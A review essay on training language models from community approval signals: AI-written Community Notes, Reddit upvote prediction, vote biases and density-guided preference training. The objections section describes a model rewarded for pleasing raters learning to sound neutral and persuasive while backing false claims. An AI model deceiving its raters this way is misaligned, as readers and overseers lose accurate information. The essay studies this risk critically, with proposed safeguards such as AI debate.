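*Better with Experience* (Fu, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger advantage for EvoNote, a system that writes notes about health. An AI judge assesses each note, and a second program turns the assessment into advice for similar cases. The advice might be to look up the original source of a statistic before writing about it. The language model retrieves the relevant advice the next time it writes, but the model itself doesn't change.

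GPT-4.1, rather than X's raters, judged EvoNote's notes better than human-written ones in 89.6% of comparisons. People who checked a sample agreed with its judgements 91% of the time. But the comparison favoured EvoNote, because X's raters had marked half of the human notes in the test as Not Helpful, and GPT-4.1 compared notes on the same four qualities that EvoNote's own feedback rewards. The result shows little about bridging, which would need to be tested by having raters from both camps on X rate EvoNote's notes.

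### Objections to training on agreement

Li and colleagues anticipated several objections to their proposal. The most serious is that a model rewarded for pleasing raters may become persuasive without being accurate. It could learn to sound neutral and assemble impressive evidence for a false claim, and raters who spend only a minute on a note might not notice. They propose keeping people as the final judges and giving them better tools. For example, one AI could argue against a note while another defends it, and the rater would decide between them.

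Keeping human raters protects against one version of this problem. If the reward model wrongly predicts what people like, notes that score well only with the simulated raters will fail with the real ones. Human raters offer less protection against a false note that they find convincing. The Community Writer checks its notes against screenshots of the sources they cite, which should catch some errors, but it relies on another AI for that check.

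A second objection is that AI notes will all sound alike, because the safest way to please both camps is to be bland. Li and colleagues suggest also rewarding drafts for novelty, and expect human writers to keep trying new things. Human notes still cover subjects that AI misses. In June 2026, 30% of posts with a Helpful note had no AI proposal. But 42% had only AI proposals, and a single system wrote most of the Helpful notes, so much of what readers see is already in that system's style. Any future models trained on those notes will partly be learning from earlier models' writing.

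AI can also write notes faster than volunteers can rate them. Li and colleagues proposed choosing posts carefully and reusing approved notes when the same claim reappears. X's allowances and the Community Writer's filters apply the first idea, apparently with success. Miller and colleagues calculate that 29% of the ratings given to the Community Writer's notes went to notes that became Helpful, compared with 17% for notes by the most successful other writers. The drawback is that programs now predict raters' opinions to decide which notes raters see. If a program wrongly predicts that people will dislike a certain kind of note, it will collect few ratings that could correct the error.

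Bouchaud and Ramaciotti point out that an accurate note on a polarizing subject may never win enough support from both sides to appear, and they recommend professional fact-checking as a complement. Li and colleagues reply that people trust Community Notes because a diverse community does the judging. The notes that succeed do seem reliable. Miller and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Matthew Allen and colleagues, who examined notes about COVID vaccines and judged 97% of them entirely accurate. But that study predates the AI writers, and the reliability of successful notes doesn't make up for accurate notes that never appear.

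The objection is weaker if the aim is to learn what a community endorses, because agreement is then much closer to what a researcher wants to measure. But bridging treats every large camp's approval as worth having. If r/AskHistorians had scored answers this way while Holocaust deniers made up a large camp of its raters, it would have been hard for a good answer about the Holocaust to qualify.

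## Training on what a community accepts instead of on all its posts

A Helpful rating on Community Notes shows what people want to see, whereas a removal shows only what moderators won't allow. A comment can break no rules and still be worthless, so even a model that learned everything it could from removals might write acceptable replies that add nothing. To find out what a community values, researchers have turned to signs of approval, mainly upvotes.

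Training on what a community accepts is meant to improve on plain imitation, such as *RedditPersona* (2026), a set of tools for fine-tuning language models on raw Reddit posts and comments. Its dataset groups 16 million comments by community, not by how readers received them.

### Predicting which comments a subreddit will upvote

In *VASTU*, Goyal, Zhan and colleagues (2026) tested whether models can recognise the comments that a subreddit values. They collected 75,000 comments posted in 15 subreddits between May 2016 and February 2017, leaving out any that moderators had removed. Half of the comments had scores in the top 5% for their subreddit. The other half had lower scores, although the paper defines this group in two ways, as everything below the 70th percentile and as the bottom 30%. The models had to tell the two halves apart.

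| Model | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Low toxicity as the only criterion | 0.45 |
| GPT-5-mini, prompted | 0.57 |
| GPT-4o-mini, prompted | 0.59 |
| DialogRPT, trained earlier to predict scores across Reddit | 0.59 |
| GPT-4o, prompted | 0.62 |
| Logistic regression, trained per subreddit | 0.69 |
| Qwen3-4B, fine-tuned | 0.70 |
| Gemma-3-4B, fine-tuned | 0.71 |
| ModernBERT, trained on all 15 subreddits together | 0.73 |
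| ModernBERT, trained per subreddit | 0.74 |

The table gives the best result for each model. Low toxicity did slightly worse than guessing, so a trainer can't use an off-the-shelf toxicity filter to find comments that people like. Training on a subreddit's own votes helped a lot. ModernBERT, a small text classifier, beat GPT-4o by 12 points.

The prompted models rejected over 80% of the highly upvoted comments when they had only simple instructions. Goyal and colleagues read 150 of GPT-4o's mistakes and found that it often marked down short jokes, swearing and references that only regulars would understand. But the rejections may also be due to the instructions, which were to judge whether a comment was in the top 5% for its subreddit. A model that took this literally would answer no nearly every time, even though half of the comments in the test were in the top 5%. The fine-tuned models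 could learn the true proportion from their training data. OpenAI has also released much stronger models since, so 0.62 is weak evidence of what prompting can achieve today.

Communities upvote different things. Supportive language was the best predictor of approval in advice subreddits, but predicted slightly lower approval in subreddits about games, science and politics. Comments in which people talked about themselves did better in advice subreddits but worse in science ones. Even so, the ModernBERT model trained on all 15 subreddits did almost as well as the models trained on each subreddit separately. It may have recognised each subreddit from the subject of the comment. It also had 15 times as much training data as each separate model, which makes the separate models' results more impressive.

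*CommunityBench* (Lin and Wei, 2026) covers far more communities, with 12,149 test items from 6,919 of them. In one task, a model receives a description of a community and a post, and picks the reply that the community liked best. It chooses from four replies on average, so guessing would be right about 25% of the time. The best of the 17 models tested, DeepSeek-V3, was right 40% of the time, compared with 39% for GPT-4o and 37% for Grok-4. All did worse on communities with few subscribers.

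The models were much better at naming the community behind a set of replies and votes. GPT-4o got 84% of these right, but it did nearly as well without the votes, so it was probably recognising what the community talks about rather than what it likes.

In another task, models predict how approval was divided among the replies. Reddit publishes only a comment's score, so Lin and Wei estimated the upvotes behind each score and gave each reply a proportional share. Each share therefore depends partly on how many people saw the reply. If 1,000 people read one reply and 100 read another, and a tenth of each group upvotes, the first gets 91% of the approval even though readers liked both equally.

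### What else goes into a score

Researchers have tested whether early votes influence later ones by casting some votes at random. *Random Voting Effects in Social-Digital Spaces* (2015) and *Rating Effects on Social News Posts and Comments* (2016) report that a single random upvote raised the average final score of a Reddit post, and a single downvote lowered it. This tendency of later voters to follow earlier ones is called herding. For comments, the upvote had no significant effect, but the downvote still lowered the average score. One early downvote can therefore make a comment look less welcome to the community than it was.

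Visibility may matter more. *Quantifying Voter Biases in Online Platforms* (2019) cites Eric Gilbert's finding that Reddit users overlooked 52% of the most popular links the first time they were submitted. The links were the same when resubmitted, so the difference came from timing and luck. The 2015 experimenters roughly estimated, but did not measure, that only 0.25% of daily visitors vote.

*GuessTheKarma* (2018) compared Reddit scores with what people prefer when they can't see votes. Players of an online game saw two images from the same subreddit and chose between them. Their choices matched the scores poorly unless the scores were far apart. When one image was in the top 5% and the other in the bottom half, players preferred the higher-scoring one almost 90% of the time. This supports the wide gap between the two groups in VASTU. It also means that a preference pair made from scores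 of 15 and 12 is mostly noise.

Active members of a subreddit were no better at this game than people who didn't use Reddit. If the votes had reflected local standards, members should have had an advantage. Images may be a special case, since anyone can enjoy a good photograph, but telling which answer r/AskHistorians readers will admire takes some knowledge of the subreddit.

Statistical corrections can help. *Counterfactual Voting Adjustment for Quality Assessment and Fairer Voting in Online Platforms* (2025) proposes a way to correct jointly for herding and an item's position on the page, which earlier methods handled separately. But no correction can show why people voted. An upvote might mean that the reader found a comment funny, agreed with it, or thought others ought to write like that, and only the last reflects an endorsed norm.

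*The Language of Approval* (2025) studied posts from 100 subreddits and found a persistent gap between the advice in community guidelines and the wording that earned upvotes. A newcomer or a model could follow the guidelines carefully and still write posts that nobody upvotes.

### Comments that moderators want more of

Moderators could supply a more deliberate sign of approval, but Reddit gives them few ways to do so. In *Mind Your Ps and Qs*, Lambert, Mok and colleagues (2026) built the Positive Queue, a browser extension that adds buttons for praise to the moderation queue. A moderator can give a post an award, add it to a weekly list of the best contributions, or post a reply explaining what was good about it. The extension also labels each post with a prediction of how well members will receive it, based on the subreddit's past votes.

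Five moderators tried it on copies of posts from their own subreddits. The researchers had contacted 49 teams with more than 2,000 moderators to find these five, so these moderators may be unusually keen on praise. Four of the 13 posts they chose to reward had the label "undesirable" or "highly undesirable", as did about 30% of the comments they chose.

Lambert and colleagues take this as a sign that the moderators weighed the prediction against their own judgment. It may even mean that, in this tiny sample, the predictions had little to do with what moderators wanted to encourage. The two labels cover the lowest 40% of predictions. If that proportion held for the posts in the study, moderators choosing at random would have picked about five posts with those labels out of 13. The moderators picked four, even though most of them had used the predictions to sort or filter the posts.

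The predictions were rough, with an average AUROC of 0.75 for posts and 0.60 for comments, so some of the mismatch is error. One moderator had another explanation, that votes favour whatever people can take in quickly, while good contributions take longer to read. The labels could also help find overlooked posts, since a post with a high prediction and few votes might be one that members would have liked if they had seen it. r/AskHistorians already compiles a weekly list of overlooked posts by hand.

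Several moderators suggested training the prediction model on their awards and on moderation logs. Awards with explanations would show a trainer that a person judged a particular comment and why, which removals usually don't. But the awards would still reflect the taste of a few people. One of the five moderators expected members of their own subreddit to resent hearing what its "cops" thought was good.

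### Training a model on votes

Votes are still the only sign of approval available in large enough numbers to train a language model. Kumar, Park and colleagues (2024) turned votes from 187 subreddits into 1.37 million preference pairs in *ComPO*. To allow for the head start that early comments get, they marked a comment as better only if it was posted later than the other and got at least twice as many upvotes. In the science forum's thread about coffee, the joke with 240 upvotes and the sourced answer with 15 would form a pair only if the joke was posted after the answer.

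They trained four versions of the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model. They trained two to imitate only the preferred comments, one with the subreddit's name in its input and one without. They trained the other two further on preference pairs, again with and without the name. GPT-4 then judged which of two answers would get more upvotes in the subreddit.

| Subject | Preference pairs beat imitation (neither with the name) | Adding the name improves training on pairs |
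|---|---|---|
| Finance | 56% | 57% |
| Science | 55% | 56% |
| History | 63% | 62% |
| Politics | 58% | 60% |
| Gender and sexuality | 55% | 55% |

Giving the imitating model the subreddit's name made almost no difference, except in history, until the model had also learned which comments did worse. When the researchers gave the best version the name of a random subreddit from the same group, its answers won only 41% to 48% of comparisons with its answers under the right name. This is good evidence that the model had learned something specific to each community, not just how to write a better comment.

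Human annotators also preferred the version with the name, though less clearly, choosing it 46.5% of the time and the version without it 37.1%. The difference was much larger in r/Conservative, at 50.6% against 27.6%. Kumar and colleagues could not recruit enough subreddit members, so they looked for people who resembled members, and 42% of the annotators were new to the subreddit they judged.

Both imitating models were trained only on the better comment in each pair. The experiment therefore shows that training on both good and bad examples works better than training on good ones alone, but not how either compares with training on everything people wrote.

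In *KARMA*, Scott and Roberts (2026) instead separated the votes from the text. They trained a reward model on 400,000 Reddit comments to predict whether a comment would score at least 40% as high as the comment it answered. They then used the reward model to train other models. Some of these responded to Reddit conversations, while others responded to ordinary chatbot requests and were given no Reddit text.

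The models that were given no Reddit text usually became less toxic. Those that responded to Reddit conversations were as likely to become more toxic as less. A trainer can therefore use a community's votes without exposing the model to its posts, and may be better off doing so. However, neither group learned to imitate Reddit comments, so this is not a comparison with training on raw posts either.

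Truthfulness fell in every condition, including for the models that were given no Reddit text. Scott and Roberts infer that the votes caused the drop. Readers often can't check a claim, and may upvote it because it is funny or confirms what they already think. The gains were modest by comparison, at most three percentage points on a test of recognising humour. The reward model also wasn't given subreddit names, so it learned what Reddit users like in general. A reward model for r/AskHistorians alone might give accuracy more weight.

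The most sensitive application so far is in r/SuicideWatch, where people in crisis look for support. In *LLUMI*, Kim, Ajit and colleagues (2026) trained the model Mistral-7B to draft replies there. It first learned to imitate the highest-scoring comments, then learned from 4,390 preference pairs. Some pairs ranked a popular comment above an unpopular one, and others ranked a popular comment above the model's own draft.

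Crowdworkers gave the model's replies an average empathy rating of 4.36, compared with 2.93 for comments from the subreddit and 4.27 for replies by GPT-5-nano. Safety ratings followed a similar pattern. Kim and colleagues then trained the model further on the crowdworkers' ratings.

It is doubtful how much of this came from the community. The model was trained on the community's votes but wrote much more formally than its members. On a formality scale from 0 to 1, its replies averaged 0.98, compared with 0.53 for the subreddit's own comments and 0.63 for GPT-5-nano's replies. The crowdworkers also preferred both AI systems to the people who post there by a wide margin. Members might not, because somebody in crisis may care more that the reply comes from a person who has been through the same thing.

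### How density-guided response optimization works

All of these methods need votes on individual comments. *Density-Guided Response Optimization*, by Patrick Gerard and Svitlana Volkova, does without them. It assumes that a community gradually filters out what it dislikes, through removals, downvotes and neglect, so that the replies it accepts resemble one another. A new reply that is close to many accepted ones is then probably acceptable too. The method has four steps:

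1. An embedding model, like the one that matched comments to rules for PluRule, gives every post and every reply a position according to its meaning.
2. For a new post, a program finds the most similar earlier posts (150 of them in the main tests) and collects the replies to them.
3. It calculates how densely those replies cluster around each candidate reply.
4. It marks the candidate in the denser area as better. The resulting preference pairs go into ordinary DPO training.

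The density around a candidate x is an average over the k collected replies:

density(x) = (1/k) × Σ exp(−d² / 2σ²)

Here d is the distance from x to one of the replies, and σ controls how quickly a reply's influence fades with distance. A reply at the same point as the candidate contributes 1, and a distant one contributes almost nothing. The program compares the logarithms of these densities, which gives the same ranking.

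Suppose somebody asks the science forum about coffee, and the program finds four accepted replies to similar questions. Three explain how quickly the body breaks down caffeine. The fourth, by a sleep researcher, says that people who expect coffee to keep them awake sleep worse whatever they drink. Candidate A is another explanation of how the body breaks down caffeine, and candidate B repeats the researcher's point exactly. With σ set to 1, the calculation could look like this:

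| | Distance to the three ordinary replies | Distance to the researcher's reply | Density |
|---|---|---|---|
| Candidate A | 1 each | 3 | (3 × 0.607 + 0.011) / 4 = 0.46 |
| Candidate B | 3 each | 0 | (3 × 0.011 + 1) / 4 = 0.26 |

The program marks A as better, although the community accepted a reply identical to B. The researcher's reply might have been the most upvoted of the four, but the formula doesn't use votes.

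### Does density match what readers prefer?

Gerard and Volkova tested the method on pairs of Reddit comments with known votes. The table shows how often each method picked the comment that readers preferred, where guessing would give 0.50. The last column shows the results for a reward model trained on votes.

| Subreddit | Density among all replies | Density near similar posts | Trained on votes |
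|---|---|---|---|
| r/AskHistorians | 0.60 | 0.72 | 0.74 |
| r/AskHR | 0.68 | 0.71 | 0.75 |
| r/AskScienceFiction | 0.49 | 0.65 | 0.72 |
| r/AskSocialScience | 0.59 | 0.64 | 0.80 |
| r/changemyview | 0.57 | 0.61 | 0.68 |
| r/AskBaking | 0.53 | 0.60 | 0.65 |
| r/AskCulinary | 0.51 | 0.57 | 0.72 |

Comparing a reply with replies to similar posts is clearly better than comparing it with everything in the subreddit. For a method that uses no votes, 0.72 in r/AskHistorians is impressive. Strict moderation may be part of the reason, since moderators there remove most answers that fall short, so a typical surviving answer is good. In r/AskCulinary, the method did only a little better than guessing. Across the subreddits, it did better on pairs where the votes were more lopsided.

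This test calculated density from all the replies in the dataset, including the ones readers had liked less, so density measured how usual a reply was. The table shows that readers somewhat prefer usual replies, but density is still a measure of a practised norm that happens to overlap with approval. On Stack Overflow, the same calculation on all comments would give thank-you comments high scores because they are common, even though moderators delete them.

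### The comparison with plain imitation

The researchers then applied the method to communities without preference labels: eating-disorder support communities on Reddit, Twitter and specialist forums, and Russian-language communities on the social network VKontakte that document an armed conflict. They compared the method with supervised fine-tuning on text from the same communities, using AI judges to pick the better of two replies. This comparison is the closest any of these studies comes to a test against raw posts.

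| Community | Density-guided model preferred to plain imitation |
|---|---|
| Eating disorders, Reddit | 53.8% ± 3.1 |
| Eating disorders, forums | 57.6% ± 3.3 |
| Eating disorders, Twitter | 56.9% ± 2.6 |
| Conflict documentation, VKontakte | 55.3% ± 2.0 |

The paper's text gives 58.8% for the Reddit community, but its table gives 53.8%. With that margin of error, 53.8% is barely distinguishable from a tie, and even 58.8% is a small advantage. The density-guided model won much more often, in 72% to 81% of comparisons, against the same base model without any training on the community.

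That base model was Pythia-2.8B, which is very small and old by current standards. In an example from the paper, a person says they are about to binge. The imitating model replies with several near-identical apologies, while the density-guided model offers encouragement and suggests pausing to breathe. The second reply is better in any community. Some of the density-guided model's advantage may come from preference training that stops a small model from repeating itself, a problem a larger model might not have. Training on density from an unrelated community would show how much of the advantage comes from this, in the same way that Kumar and colleagues swapped subreddit names.

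The judges were GPT-5-nano, Claude 4.5 Haiku and Gemini 2.5 Flash. On 200 examples, their combined verdict matched the majority of three human experts 78% of the time. If the other 22% were random errors, a measured win rate of 56% would mean a true win rate of about 61%. But if the AI judges all favor fluent text and experts don't, the true advantage could be smaller or absent. The paper reports how often experts agreed with the judges, but not how often the experts preferred the density-guided model.

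The experiment compares two models that learned from the same posts in different ways, so even a large advantage wouldn't show that endorsement is a better signal than raw posts. The paper lists upvotes, replies and reposts as signs of acceptance but doesn't specify how many a post needs to count as accepted.

Following their instructions, the judges scored replies for relevance and for authenticity, meaning how well a reply matched the community's usual tone and manner. A model could therefore win by writing more typical replies than its rival, whether or not members think people ought to write that way.

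### When acceptance is harmful

The difference between what members typically post and what the community endorses is most serious in the eating-disorder communities. Gerard and Volkova had good reasons to choose these communities, since general-purpose models often sound false there, outsiders would misjudge what is appropriate, and asking members to rate distressing posts could harm them. The researchers worked with clinicians to prepare the data.

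But suppose that members of such a forum regularly congratulate one another on eating less. A reply that does the same would resemble many earlier ones, members might upvote it, and an AI judge would rate it relevant and authentic. Yet many of the same members, if asked on a calmer day, might say that nobody should encourage a stranger to starve. A model trained on acceptance would then learn the habit instead of the norm that members endorse. If members did endorse the habit, acceptance would accurately reflect their norms but the model would still be dangerous, so better measurement can't solve the whole problem. The method has no safeguard against this, and the researchers say that any correction must come from filtering the data or restricting the finished model.

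It can also go wrong where a community's habits are harmless. In an exchange about semaglutide, a weight-loss drug, someone argued that versions mixed by pharmacies are not necessarily unsafe. A member who has taken the Hippocratic oath answered that nobody knows where the ingredients come from. The program had to rank two artificial replies to the same comment. One asked whether there was really a shortage, and the other defined the keto diet. The program ranked the definition higher. Both replies were far from anything the community had accepted, so the densities were mostly noise, but the program has to rank one reply higher, and the model then learns from that ranking.

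Gerard and Volkova acknowledge these limits, writing that "behavioral acceptance should not be treated as normative endorsement or consent." Accepted posts reflect moderators and active members, and leave out people who only read or have left. Coordinated groups could also shift the result by flooding a community with posts or votes. Gerard and Volkova recommend the method only for stable communities whose values suit the model's purpose, and consider it a tool for analysis that isn't ready for deployment.

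### Learning from removals and rules directly

Removals and rules could supply some of what acceptance lacks, because a moderator who removes a common kind of comment is rejecting something typical. So far, the systems trained on them mostly classify comments rather than write them. ModQ, for example, picks the rule that a comment broke. *MoMoE* (2025) fine-tunes small language models as experts on particular communities or kinds of violation. Each model classifies a comment as undesirable or not, given the preceding comment and the relevant rules. Lin and Wei mention moderation logs and explicit rules as signals that future work could add to votes. It seems nobody has yet published a model that writes comments after training directly on a community's removals.

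Goyal and colleagues point out that a model that recognises valued comments could serve as a reward model. A model that recognises comments moderators would remove could also serve as one, but used alone it would give the highest score to anything inoffensive, such as "Interesting question!" A trainer could instead use a model trained on removals to discard candidates that moderators would probably reject, then use a model trained on votes to rank the rest. In the science forum, this would discard the joke about being up at 4 a.m., even though the model trained on votes would favour it.

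These methods have not yet been tested against imitating raw posts. A fair test would train copies of one model on equal amounts of text from the same community. One copy would imitate everything, including removed comments. A second would imitate only comments that moderators had approved or readers had upvoted. A third would imitate everything and then learn from preference pairs. Leaving out removed comments would help mainly with local norms, because moderators miss most violations of Reddit-wide norms.

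The judges would need to be community members, and the researchers would need to ask them which reply people there ought to write. If the researchers asked which reply sounded most like the community, the judges might well pick the copy trained on all its posts.
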